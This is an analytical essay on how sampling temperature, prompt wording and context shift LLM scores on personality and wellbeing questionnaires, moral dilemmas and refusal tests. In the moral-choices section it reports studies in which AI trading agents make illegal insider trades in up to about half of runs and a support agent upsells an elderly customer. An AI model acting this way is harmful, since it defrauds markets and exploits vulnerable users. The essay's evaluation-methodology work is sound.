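For *LLMs Simulate Big Five Personality Traits*, Sorokovikova, Rezagholi and colleagues (2024) gave three models a 120-item questionnaire. They ran Llama 2 70B and Mixtral at temperatures 0.3, 0.7 and 1, and GPT-4 at 1, 1.5 and 2. They used two versions of the prompt, one with "Answer as if you were a person" added, and repeated every condition five times.

Between temperatures 0.3 and 1, none of Llama 2's scores moved by more than 0.21 points on the 1-to-5 scale, and none of Mixtral's moved by more than 0.12. Llama 2's scores were all between 2.6 and 3.6, so drift toward the midpoint of 3 could not have changed them much.

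The five repeats add less evidence than they seem to. For Llama 2 and Mixtral, the standard deviation across repeats was 0.00 for every trait in every condition. Each trait has 24 items, so a one-point change to a single rating in one repeat would have given a standard deviation of about 0.02. Apparently, no ratings changed between repeats, even at temperature 1.

But ratings did change between temperatures. With the first prompt, Llama 2's Conscientiousness score fell from 3.13 to 2.92, or about five points in total over 24 items. Temperature can't change which rating is most probable, so some of these changes must have come from sampling less probable ratings. If each repeat had been sampled afresh, the repeats would have differed too. The researchers may have reused a random seed or received cached replies, in which case each score comes from a single run.

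GPT-4's repeats did vary. Its Extraversion rose from 3.68 at temperature 1 to 3.85 at temperature 2 with the first prompt, but only from 3.80 to 3.81 with the second. Its Agreeableness stayed near 4.2 even at temperature 2, with no sign of drift towards 3. We would expect this stability if post-training had concentrated its ratings. Sorokovikova and colleagues consider their temperature results inconclusive. The extra sentence in the prompt had a larger effect than any change in temperature, lowering Mixtral's Openness from 3.75 to 3.42 at temperature 0.3.

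A larger experiment also found that temperature had little effect. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, told 14 models to act as a teacher and gave them the HEXACO-60, which has 60 statements and measures six traits, including emotionality and "honesty-humility". They tested five temperatures from 0 to 1 and asked for each rating ten times, on a scale from 0 to 6. They scored each statement by the most common of the ten answers, which made it likely that they would find little effect.

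The most common answer is usually the most probable one, which for a one-token rating is the same at every temperature. Using the most common answer also hides changes in spread. If a model gives ten 5s at temperature 0, and four 5s, three 4s and three 3s at temperature 1, the most common answer is 5 both times, although the mean has fallen from 5 to 4.1.

The rule for one-token answers doesn't apply to models that reason first, and their scores changed more. In six of the seven models that answered without reasoning, no trait changed by more than 0.35 points between any two temperatures. In the seven reasoning models, each model's largest change in a trait ranged from 0.35 points for GLM-Z1-9B to 1.65 for DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-235B ran in both modes, and its largest change was 0.2 points without reasoning and 0.5 with it.

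The two largest changes in score in the experiment may be faults in single runs. DeepSeek-R1 scored between 1.40 and 1.75 on Emotionality at four of the temperatures, but 3.05 at 0.75. Baichuan2-7B, the exception among the models without reasoning, scored 2.25 on Honesty-Humility at 0.75 and between 3.4 and 4.0 at the other temperatures. If temperature were the cause, we would expect at least part of the effect to remain at a temperature of 1.

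Jiang and colleagues also had the models write what they would do, and why, in 88 dilemmas from school life. Nine experts assigned each answer to one of psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's three levels of moral reasoning. People at level 1 avoid punishment or seek their own advantage, those at level 2 follow social rules, and those at level 3 reason from general principles. In English, no model's average level changed by more than 0.11 between temperatures. DeepSeek-V3, for example, averaged 2.00 at four of the five temperatures and 1.99 at the other. This is a coarse measure, because two answers can recommend different actions and still be at the same level.

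Switching from English to Chinese appeared to matter far more, raising DeepSeek-R1's average from 1.97 to 2.92 at temperature 0. But the Chinese results may contain a copying error, since GLM-Z1-9B and Qwen3-235B without reasoning have identical scores on all five kinds of dilemma at three temperatures.

### Neuroticism and Extraversion from 0 to 2

*Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) is the clearest report of a temperature effect. It tested six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. The models answered the 60-item BFI-2, a newer version of the Big Five Inventory, as if they were people taking a personality test. Each model rated each item once at each temperature.

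As the temperature rose, Neuroticism fell (r = −0.59) and Extraversion rose (r = 0.50). The correlations for Agreeableness (−0.19), Conscientiousness (0.16) and Openness (0.02) were not statistically significant.

The paper doesn't report how many data points these correlations are based on, but the significance tests give a clue. Six models at 21 temperatures make 126 points. With that many, any correlation beyond about 0.175 in either direction is significant at the 5% level, so the Agreeableness result would have been significant. If the researchers averaged the six models and used one point per temperature, the threshold is 0.43, which is consistent with the reported significance of all five results.

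The estimates are rough because there are only 21 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.81 to −0.21 for Neuroticism and from 0.09 to 0.77 for Extraversion. The p-values are about 0.005 and 0.02, so a standard correction for testing five traits would leave only Neuroticism significant. These figures also assume the scores are equally noisy at all temperatures, but Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou observed fairly steady variation up to temperature 0.5 and unstable responses above it.

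A correlation also doesn't measure how large a change is. If average Neuroticism fell in a straight line from 2.60 to 2.55 as temperature rose, the correlation would be −1, even though the difference would be too small to notice in conversation. The paper doesn't report how many points the scores changed per unit of temperature.

Drift toward the midpoint of 3 would explain the signs only if the models' average started above 3 on Neuroticism and below 3 on Extraversion. In Sorokovikova and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 and Mixtral scored about 2.1 to 2.3 on Neuroticism and 3.7 to 3.9 on Extraversion, so drift would raise the first score and lower the second. Llama 2 scored about 3.4 on Neuroticism, so a group of small models could conceivably start above the midpoint on that trait, but Llama 2 was also above the midpoint on Extraversion.

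Drift therefore probably doesn't explain the rise in Extraversion, and it can explain the fall in Neuroticism only if these six models differ from GPT-4 and Mixtral. Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou have published their data, so others could check the starting scores.

The scores could also have moved away from the midpoint at first because the less probable ratings were skewed to one side, which low temperatures hide. Invalid replies are another possible cause, since small models often produce something other than a number at temperatures near 2. The paper doesn't describe how such replies were handled. If they were dropped, the scores at high temperatures would come only from the items that still got a valid answer.

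Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou suggest a parallel with human creativity, treating a high temperature as a rough stand-in for it. They cite research in which neurotic people were less creative and extraverted people more so. The parallel is weak because raising the temperature flattens the distribution over the five ratings whatever the item is about. Also, openness, the trait psychologists associate most closely with creativity, had almost no correlation with temperature.

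### A wellbeing scale for language models

Wellbeing questionnaires use the same kind of ratings. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025, updated May 2026) used one to ask how researchers might measure a model's welfare if it has any, a question they leave open. A companion experiment compares the models' stated preferences with their behavior.

The researchers adapted the Ryff scale, in which people rate 42 statements about their autonomy, ability to manage their surroundings, personal growth, relationships, purpose in life and self-acceptance. For example, they changed a statement about conversations with family and friends to one about thoughtful exchanges with others. Ratings run from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). After the researchers reverse 21 of the ratings, the total ranges from 42 to 294, and higher totals indicate greater wellbeing.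 A model that gives every statement the same rating scores 168, the midpoint.

The model saw each statement in a separate conversation, so it couldn't look back at earlier answers to make new ones consistent. It was told to give the number first, with an optional short explanation after it, and to answer as itself, without playing a character or guessing what an AI should say.

Most of the models that Tagliabue and Dung tried refused to answer such questions, some 80% to 100% of the time, so the experiment used models that would answer: Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Hermes 3, an open-weight model based on Llama 3.1 70B. This is a selected group, because developers decide through training whether a model denies having feelings, expresses uncertainty or simply answers.

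Each model completed the scale once at temperature 0 and 20 times at 0.7. It then completed it under five changes to the prompt that left the statements and the rating scale alone:

- put the reply in a block of computer code
- end every sentence with a random mathematical symbol
- add a flower emoji after every word
- first judge whether a dialogue between two people who doubt themselves is suitable for a newspaper
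- assume a dislike of cats for the conversation

The table gives the total scores. The results for the changed prompts are averages at temperature 0.7.

| Condition | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 3.7 | Hermes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, temperature 0 | 183 | 174 | 215 | 179 |
| Plain prompt, temperature 0.7 | 177.7 | 170.3 | 210.0 | 160.7 |
| Code block | 204.0 | 190.6 | 212.6 | 165.2 |
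| Mathematical symbols | 194.1 | 172.2 | 194.4 | 173.4 |
| Flower emoji | 199.1 | 175.0 | refused | 182.9 |
| Dialogue | 198.7 | 202.2 | 253.1 | 167.3 |
| Dislike of cats | 195.5 | 198.0 | 235.7 | 154.7 |

### Lower wellbeing at temperature 0.7

All four models reported lower wellbeing at temperature 0.7 than at 0. The difference was about 0.1 points per statement on the seven-point scale for the Claude models and 0.44 for Hermes.

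Tagliabue and Dung report that the change is statistically significant. Their test treats the single run at temperature 0 as an exact value, which is reasonable only if greedy decoding would give the same total again. The Claude models' totals at temperature 0 were 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations above their averages at 0.7, so someone who saw one completed questionnaire couldn't reliably tell which temperature produced it.

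Drift towards the midpoint of 168 can explain the Claude results. All three Claude models started above it at temperature 0 and moved towards it, so their lower scores don't require any change in how they represent their own wellbeing. Hermes also started above 168 but ended below it, so drift alone can't explain its whole drop. A lean towards less favorable ratings, hidden by greedy decoding, could produce this result.

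### Large shifts from small changes to the prompt

For the Claude models, the largest shift from a changed prompt was five to nine times the shift from temperature. Opus 4's score rose by 26 points when it had to put its reply in a code block, and Sonnet 3.7's rose by 43 when it first had to judge the dialogue. Hermes's score shifted by 18 points with temperature, almost as much as its largest shift from a changed prompt, which was 22 points with flower emoji. Tagliabue and Dung advise caution about the Hermes result because the service they used to run the model produced many errors.

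All the comparisons were significant except the code block for Hermes and Sonnet 3.7 and the mathematical symbols for Sonnet 4. Sonnet 3.7 refused to rate so many statements in the flower condition that the researchers excluded it, although the model had rated the same statements under every other prompt.

The dialogue condition also asked for a rating of the dialogue from 1 to 10. The scoring program discarded replies with two different numbers, but if a reply contained only the dialogue rating, the program could have counted it as the wellbeing rating. This error is unlikely to have caused the Claude models' higher scores. Half the statements are reversed, so giving the dialogue the same rating each time would have moved a model's score towards 168, and the Claude models' scores moved away from 168.

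Tagliabue and Dung conclude that their questionnaire doesn't track one stable welfare state. They consider consistency across prompts with the same meaning a minimum requirement for such a measure, and none of the four models met it. The models may have no welfare, or they may have welfare states that they can't observe or report in this format.

### Scores that moved together

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored higher under all five changed prompts, although one of Sonnet 4's increases was not significant, and Hermes scored higher under four. Each model's answers within a condition were also coherent, even though it gave them in separate conversations. Tagliabue and Dung compare this to a radio on which a slight turn of the dial brings in a different but complete station. On this view, a model has several coherent ways of describing itself, and small features of the prompt determine which one it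 uses.

They suggest that directions in the model's internal activity might correspond to these self-descriptions, but allow that some of the pattern may be a statistical artifact. They note that some philosophers see such rapid switches as support for the idea that, if language models are persons, each conversation creates a new one. That conclusion requires further assumptions about what makes someone the same person over time.

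The shift of all five averages in the same direction is weaker evidence than it appears, because each is compared with the same baseline, the plain prompt. If the six averages fell in random order, the plain prompt's would be the lowest or highest one time in three, and the other five would then all seem to have moved in the same direction. The simplest description of Opus 4's results is that the plain prompt was unusual, since it averaged 178 while the five changed prompts averaged between 194 and 204.

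Neutral answers might explain why. With the plain prompt at temperature 0.7, Opus 4 averaged 4.2 per statement and Sonnet 4 averaged 4.1, where 4 means "neither agree nor disagree". Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that models trained to express uncertainty about themselves may favor the middle of the scale. If an extra task makes a model hedge less, almost any extra task could raise its score. Counting the 4s in the published answers under each prompt would test this. The explanation fits Sonnet 3.7 less well, because its baseline was already 5.0 per statement and the mathematical symbols lowered its score.

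The coherence within conditions can also be interpreted in more than one way. The researchers counted a questionnaire as consistent if the ratings in at least four of the six areas had a standard deviation below 2. Nearly all the questionnaires passed, which rules out random answers, because ratings spread evenly across the seven options would have a standard deviation of exactly 2. But a model that answered 4 every time would also pass, with a standard deviation of 0.

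Individual ratings can also change while their total stays steady. Opus 4's total had a standard deviation of only 4.8 points across the 20 runs with the plain prompt. If the answers varied independently, that is a standard deviation of about 0.7 points per answer, so many ratings could have changed from one run to the next.

### Why the studies disagree

To compare the changes, the table expresses each as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores.

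| Study | Temperatures | Answers per item | Scoring | Largest change with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorokovikova and colleagues | 0.3 to 1; GPT-4 at 1 to 2 | 5 | Mean | 5% for Llama 2, 4% for GPT-4, 3% for Mixtral |
| Jiang and colleagues | 0 to 1 | 10 | Most common answer | Up to 6% in six of seven models without reasoning |
| Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou | 0 to 2 | 1 | Mean | Not reported |
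| Tagliabue and Dung | 0 and 0.7 | 1 at 0, 20 at 0.7 | Total | About 2% for the Claude models, 7% for Hermes |

The studies disagree less about the size of the effect than their conclusions suggest. Tagliabue and Dung report a significant drop in the Claude models' scores, but relative to the scale, it is less than half as large as the change in Llama 2 that Sorokovikova and colleagues found inconclusive. Tagliabue and Dung ran 42 statements twenty times, which is enough to detect a shift of a tenth of a point per statement, while Sorokovikova and colleagues had only five repeats, which may all be copies of one run and are not enough to detect a shift that small.

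The results also depend on how answers are scored. A mean changes whenever a model gives a less common rating more often, but the most common answer usually stays the same. Scoring by the most common answer, as the teacher-role study did, would therefore have missed most of the drop that Tagliabue and Dung found.

The correlations reported by Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou are harder to compare with the rest because theirs is the only study to test small models above temperature 1. In their data, responses became unstable somewhere above 0.5. GPT-4 is the only other model here tested up to temperature 2, and its scores stayed within 0.17 points.

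## Moral choices and refusals at different temperatures

A questionnaire score is an average, so a few changed ratings hardly affect it, but an AI agent either makes an illegal trade or doesn't. If the rate of such trades rises from 2% to 30%, the change matters to anyone who relies on the agent, even though the agent still declines most of the time.

### Insider trading at eleven temperatures

The largest temperature effect comes from a simulated insider-trading scenario in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), taken from earlier work by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn. A scripted history casts the model as a company's trading agent and ends with one decision, whether to trade on inside information. Software then checks whether the model makes the trade in its next reply.

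The researchers ran seven models at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They fixed top-p at 1, so it never excluded a token. Each model went through the scenario 300 times at each temperature, for a total of 23,100 runs.

| Model | Share of runs with an illegal trade |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | About 0% at every temperature |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 59–76%, declining slightly as temperature rose |
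| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at temperature 0, 53.3% at 0.6, lower above that |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at temperature 0, about 30% from 0.7 upwards |

Libert and colleagues don't assign the seventh model, Llama 3.3 70B, to any of these patterns.

DeepSeek's rise of 48 percentage points is the largest reported change. With 300 runs at each temperature, the standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so chance can't explain it. Someone who tested DeepSeek only at temperature 0 would find an illegal trade in about 1 in 19 runs, while a company using the same model at temperature 0.6 would see one in about half of its runs.

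The results for the three models that never traded are harder to interpret. No trades in 300 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, and the rate would also stay constant if the service ignored the temperature setting. Libert and colleagues suggest that the models may have a firm disposition against insider trading, or may have learned during training to recognize and refuse this published scenario. The models also made no illegal trades in another 27,000 runs with different names, wording or layout. But every version kept the structure of the original scenario, so we can't tell from these runs which explanation is right.

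### Why a rare act can become common

DeepSeek's rate rose to about half and then fell. This couldn't happen if the agent were choosing between two one-token answers, but it writes a longer reply, and the early tokens can affect its decision.

A hypothetical agent begins by discussing either the legal risk of a tip or the possible profit. It always trades if it starts with the profit and never trades if it starts with the risk. At temperature 1, it starts with the profit 30% of the time, so it trades illegally in 30% of runs. The same model trades illegally in 16% of runs at temperature 0.5, in 6% at temperature 0.3, and never under greedy decoding.

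Qwen's rate rose faster than this, with more than half of the increase coming between temperatures 0 and 0.3. At 0.3 it already traded in about 16% of runs. The tokens that determined its decision were probably closer in probability. If the two openings split 55 to 45 at temperature 1, the less likely one still appears 34% of the time at temperature 0.3.

Mistral's slight decline fits the same account in reverse. Trading was its usual choice, so more randomness gave the alternatives a better chance.

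### Near-certain and borderline decisions

A decision is near-certain if the model makes the same choice in almost every run, and borderline if a different choice has a substantial probability. The preference gap puts numbers on the distinction. The table shows how often a model would take an action that it usually declines, per million decisions, if each decision were a single token:

| Preference gap against the action | T = 0.5 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
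|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (borderline) | 401,000 | 429,000 | 450,000 |
| 2 (leaning) | 18,000 | 54,000 | 119,000 |
| 8 (near-certain) | 0.1 | 11 | 335 |

With a gap of 8, the model declines more than 99.9% of the time at all three temperatures, and a test of 300 runs would probably find no exceptions at any of them. Near-certain decisions hold in that sense, but raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 makes exceptions about 3,000 times as common. Over millions of decisions, this could lead to hundreds of harmful acts instead of none.

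Borderline decisions change little in this table because they are already close to an even split. They change most near temperature 0, where greedy decoding picks the slightly more likely answer every time.

Whether a decision is borderline depends on the situation as well as the model. In another scenario from Libert and colleagues, a support agent can recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who has already declined it because of their budget. At temperature 0.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the plan in 96% of runs when the extra cost was trivial, but in 2% when it was half the customer's monthly pension. At some price in between, the model's choices are presumably close to evenly split, and temperature would have more effect there than at either extreme.

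Current models seem to give the same answer almost every time to many of the dilemmas that researchers use. In Madur's experiment, for example, the moral verdicts rarely changed between samples, although the ethical framework that a model gave as its reason varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios.

### Noise that a lower temperature did not remove

Libert and colleagues repeated a set of 300 runs six times at the same temperature to measure the noise in their results. The share of illegal trades varied by 3 to 10 percentage points between sets, and lowering the temperature didn't reduce this variation.

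Ordinary sampling error could account for much of the variation. The highest and lowest of six sets of 300 runs will differ by about 7 percentage points on average if the true rate is 50%, and by about 3 if it is 5%. Temperature affects this error only by changing how often the model trades. Mistral's rate was similar at every temperature, so its sampling error would have been similar too.

At temperature 0, DeepSeek made illegal trades in 16 of 300 runs (5.3%), so its replies must have differed between runs. If greedy decoding had always produced the same reply, the rate would have been either 0% or 100%.

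Rounding could be the cause, as it was for the varying replies about Richard Feynman at temperature 0. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured the effect of rounding on greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on problems from a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points across the combinations. The variation almost disappeared with a 32-bit format, which keeps more digits.

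Runs at temperature 0 may also not be independent. If a server is equally busy throughout one set of 300 runs, rounding may push many of them in the same direction, and a set run at a quieter hour may come out differently. That would keep the variation between sets high even without random draws. Libert and colleagues didn't test this, but an experimenter could by comparing runs sent together with runs spread over several days.

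### Refusals across repeated runs

Safety tests often use a single reply to decide whether a model refuses a harmful request. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested how often repeated replies agree. Four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

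Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 replies. The table gives the share of requests with mixed labels:

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
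| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Higher temperatures generally produced more mixed results, but most of the increase for Gemma and Qwen 3 came by temperature 0.3. This resembles the early rise in illegal trades in the larger Qwen model.

One different label is enough to make a result mixed, so a mixed result doesn't mean that the model was undecided. If each reply has a 2% chance of getting a different label, a set of five replies will be mixed about 10% of the time and a set of 20 about a third of the time. This is partly why the last column is higher than the others. On a stricter measure, which counts a request as mixed only if fewer than 16 of the 20 replies agreed, 7–12% of requests were mixed.

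The borderline requests were concentrated in certain topics. Of 112 requests about copyright, 89% fell below the 16-reply threshold, while none of the 15 about self-harm did. Larsen suggests that safety training gives models clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. He sorted the requests by keywords, so the categories are approximate.

Some of the disagreement was between a refusal and a hedged reply. The average share of mixed requests fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, and to 17.8% when he counted it as full compliance.

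The judge also added noise, since it ran at its default temperature of 1. To measure this, Larsen looked at requests for which all five replies at temperature 0 were identical. Any mixed labels for these must come from the judge. He found them for one of 643 such requests to Llama and nine of 154 to Qwen 2.5. If the judge were equally inconsistent on all 876 requests to Qwen 2.5, it would produce about 51 mixed results. Larsen observed 81 at temperature 0, so the judge could account for over half of that model's apparent instability. By the same calculation, it would account for only one or two of Llama's roughly 45 mixed results.

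### How many replies a test needs

Larsen recommends one reply per request under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures, more at high temperatures, and ten when a test combines several temperatures. He bases this on how often a smaller sample gives the same label as the majority of the full set. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as the judge, a single reply matched the majority of five in 98.7% of cases at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. With three replies, agreement at temperature 1 rose to 94.8%.

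These percentages are somewhat too high, because the full set includes the replies being tested. If a model were equally likely to refuse or comply, neither answer would be more typical of it, yet a single reply from a set of five would still match the set's majority 69% of the time.

The recommendation also helps measure only what the model usually does at the chosen temperature. One greedy reply can show this well for temperature 0 and still be a poor guide to temperature 1. Finding rare acts takes many more runs. Qwen3 235B made an illegal trade in 1.7% of runs at temperature 0, so a test of ten runs would miss this behavior 84% of the time. A tester needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, an act that has a probability of 1%.

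### What an average can hide

Average refusal rates can make models look safer at high temperatures when their replies may only be less coherent. In Larsen's data, full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0% of replies, although labels were also least consistent there. He suggests that the models wrote less coherent text at that setting and so failed to provide what was requested. In the teacher-role experiment by Jiang and colleagues, who also used prompts designed to bring out moral flaws, some models gave fewer harmful replies at higher temperatures. The researchers interpret this as greater ethical robustness, but Larsen's explanation might also apply.

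Totals can also stay the same while many individual decisions change. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a test of everyday decisions from 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice. They wrote five questions for each post, with four possible actions per question, each expressing a different value, such as security, achievement or benevolence. The main experiment, run at or near temperature 0, counted how often ten models chose each of ten values. These counts correlated only weakly (0.32) with the models' scores on a questionnaire about the same values, so the models' stated values were a poor guide to their choices.

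The researchers then repeated the decisions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 at temperatures 0.5 and 1. For each model, they used a chi-squared test to check whether the distribution of chosen values differed across the three temperatures. The statistics were 1.1, 2.1, 1.1 and 5.9, far below the 28.9 needed for significance at the 5% level. The researchers concluded that temperature doesn't affect their results.

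This is good evidence that the overall mix of values was stable, but the test doesn't compare individual decisions. If 100 choices change from security to achievement and another 100 change the other way, the totals stay the same.

The statistics are also lower than independent samples would normally produce. With ten values and three temperatures, such samples would give an average statistic of about 18 even if temperature had no effect. The lower values could arise if the models faced the same questions each time and mostly repeated their choices. If the test used raw counts and the changes had no overall direction, the expected statistic would be about 20 times the share of choices that differ between two temperatures. Very roughly, GPT-4o would have changed 5% of its choices and DeepSeek 30%. If the test used percentages instead, this calculation doesn't apply, and the test could have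 missed real differences in the totals. The researchers' published data could settle both points.

People's decisions vary too. The researchers gave human participants five of the questions twice in one session, with the actions in a different order, and the answers matched only 69% of the time.

Averages can mislead in the other direction as well, by making firm decisions look like coin flips. Libert and colleagues measure "decisiveness" as

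D = 1 − 4 · p(1 − p)

where p is the share of runs in which the model acts. They average the result over five levels of severity. D is 1 if the model always or never acts at each level, and 0 if it acts half the time. In a scenario about disclosing a financial company's data policies, six of nine models scored below 0.2, and the researchers conclude that the same prompt produces opposite decisions about half the time. But they calculate p by averaging over five wordings. A model that always disclosed in two wordings and never in the other three would have p = 0.4 and D = 0.04, although it never changed its answer to any single prompt.

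### Comparing decisions one by one

An older experiment avoided this problem by comparing each choice with the same model's choice at another temperature. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, put 472 moral dilemmas in Chinese to four models at temperatures 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each dilemma had two options, and the model also rated how certain it was from 1 to 3. The table gives the lowest and highest agreement between any two temperatures:

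| Model | Same option | Same certainty rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2-6B | 79–84% | 66–75% |
| Ernie-Bot-turbo | 97–99% | 94–100% |
| Gemini Pro | 88–100% | 77–94% |
| GPT-3.5 | 93–100% | 65–89% |

Most of these models' choices stayed the same across temperatures, and the reported strength of a preference usually varied more than its direction. This pattern is familiar, though the models are now several generations old.

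Even the changed choices may have had little to do with temperature. When Liu and colleagues asked ChatGLM the same questions three times, it chose the same option all three times in only 56% of dilemmas. Each dilemma had two options, so any two of its answers agreed about 71% of the time, which is lower than its agreement between different temperatures. The other three models changed their answers about as often across repeated runs as across temperatures. A temperature test therefore needs repeated runs at a single temperature for comparison.

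The kidney-allocation experiment in *Who Gets the Kidney?* gives another reason for caution. In the scenario about one extra drink a day, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and both DeepSeek models chose B every time at temperature 0, A every time at temperature 1, and B every time at temperature 2. Random sampling between two nearly tied options wouldn't produce such unanimous answers. Temperature is also an unlikely cause, because all five models would have had to switch to A at temperature 1 and back to B at temperature 2.

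The answers at temperature 1 came from the main experiment, while those at 0 and 2 came from the smaller additional test. Some other difference between the two sets of runs, such as a mistake in the patients' descriptions, would explain the pattern better than temperature would. Rerunning all three temperatures together with identical prompts would show whether the reversal is real.

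## Temperature compared with wording, context and question format

A temperature effect can look large or small depending on what we compare it with. In Tagliabue and Dung's wellbeing experiment, for example, small changes to the prompt moved the Claude models' scores much more than temperature did. A preference that a model really holds should survive rewording and, arguably, a change of task or question format. Several experiments from 2026 measured the effects of such changes, but few also varied temperature under the same conditions.

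### Fifteen countries in five contexts

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) make the closest comparison in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, where they varied temperature, wording and context on the same questions. The context was the task the model was doing when it made a choice, which was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or simply answering the question (the "neutral" context). They named the task in a line before the question, and in a line after it they told the model to carry out the task and state its preference. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing.

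In the first of two experiments, five models compared 15 countries in pairs on six questions. Four questions were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes" or cooler people, and two had a factual basis (democracy and life expectancy). Each model saw every pair 20 times in each order for each question and each of the five contexts, which makes 126,000 prompts per model. Across both experiments, the models made over 1.2 million choices.

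The researchers then tested whether the model's choices differed between each pair of contexts. Five contexts make ten pairs, so six questions give 60 tests per model. For Llama-3.3-70B, 22 of the 60 tests (37%) were significant. Across all five models, 111 of 300 were significant, which is also 37%, but the share for individual models ranged from 25% for the smallest Llama model to 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

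With Llama-3.3-70B only, they repeated the experiment at five lower temperatures and with a reworded prompt:

| Change | Significant tests | Expected by chance | Mean rank correlation | Mean change in a country's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 to 0.2–0.8 | 7 of 120 | 6 | 0.992–0.993 | 0.20–0.22 places |
| Temperature 1 to 0 | 1 of 30 | 1.5 | 0.976 | 0.54 places |
| Wording | 3 of 30 | 1.5 | 0.985 | 0.36 places |
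| Context | 22 of 60 | 3 | 0.924 | 1.03 places |

The average rank change for context covers only the four subjective questions, where context had more effect, so the last column makes the contrast look somewhat larger than it is.

Of the 150 temperature tests, 8 were significant, or about 5%. We would expect about that many if temperature had no effect, because each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The changes in rank also don't look like an effect of temperature. They were about the same size whether the temperature fell to 0.8 or to 0.2, although a larger change in temperature should have a larger effect. A shift of 0.2 places may just be normal variation between runs, and a second run at temperature 1 could confirm this.

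The larger shift at temperature 0 is harder to interpret because Trhlik and colleagues treated greedy decoding as deterministic and ran it only once. Each country's rank at that setting therefore depends on one answer for each ordering of each pair, instead of 20.

This experiment is better evidence than the temperature check in *Utility Engineering* because the model wrote its reasoning before choosing, so the result didn't follow automatically from the algebra for one-token answers. However, it covers only one model and no temperature above 1. It doesn't include a temperature sweep for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model whose choices depended most on context.

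### Rewording is more than noise

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing is incidental noise. Only 3 of 30 tests were significant, which seems to support their conclusion, since chance alone would produce 3 or more about 19% of the time.

But this test can miss real changes. For each pair of countries, it compares how often one of them won under the two conditions, then adds up the differences over all 105 pairs, so differences in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose each pair is listed alphabetically and the test counts wins for the first country. If a new wording made Japan equally more popular in all 14 of its pairs, the first country would gain in six of them and lose in eight, so the total difference would be close to zero.

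Trhlik and colleagues also ran a test without this weakness, which compares each country's rank across the 20 repeats. Rewording significantly changed the rank in at least one context for 31 of the 90 combinations of country and question. The equivalent figure was 2 at temperature 0.2 and none at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. So rewording affected the model's preferences, and clearly more than temperature did.

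Changing the context affected 68 of the 90 combinations, but this count is inflated relative to the one for wording because there were ten comparisons for context and only five for wording. Differences were significant in 36% of the individual context comparisons and 9% of the wording comparisons. These percentages are directly comparable because they come from the same model, questions and test.

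The 9% applies to one mild paraphrase, which replaced words such as "writing" with "producing". Results from other experiments with reworded prompts vary widely. Mistral-7B changed most of its ratings in the experiment by Du and colleagues, while the five newer models that Madur tested almost always kept their moral verdicts.

Rewording can also change how models rank against each other. *GYROval* cites a study by Mizrahi and colleagues in which 15 of 25 ordinary benchmark tasks had at least one pair of paraphrases that ranked the models in roughly opposite orders. It also cites an experiment with 100 prompt templates for a knowledge test, where scores varied by about 10% but the ranking of models stayed mostly the same. Neither result concerns values, but together they show that the effect of wording in general can't be reliably judged from a single paraphrase.

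### What a change of context does

Trhlik and colleagues measured how far each model favors the richer countries of the "Global North" by subtracting those countries' average rank from the average rank of the others. For Llama-3.3-70B, the gap on subjective questions was 2.7 places in the neutral context and 0.7 in the vlog script. Rewording changed the gap by at most about 0.3 places in any context. All five models leaned further towards the Global South in the vlog script, and further towards the North in the neutral context, than they did on average. Earlier researchers who used only a neutral prompt would therefore have overestimated how much these models generally favor the North.

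On the two factual questions, the same model's gap was 7.5 places in every context, which is the highest possible value. The model put all seven northern countries above all eight others, so the gap could change only if a northern country fell below one of the others. Countries could still change places within each group without affecting the gap, and five of the 20 tests on these questions were significant.

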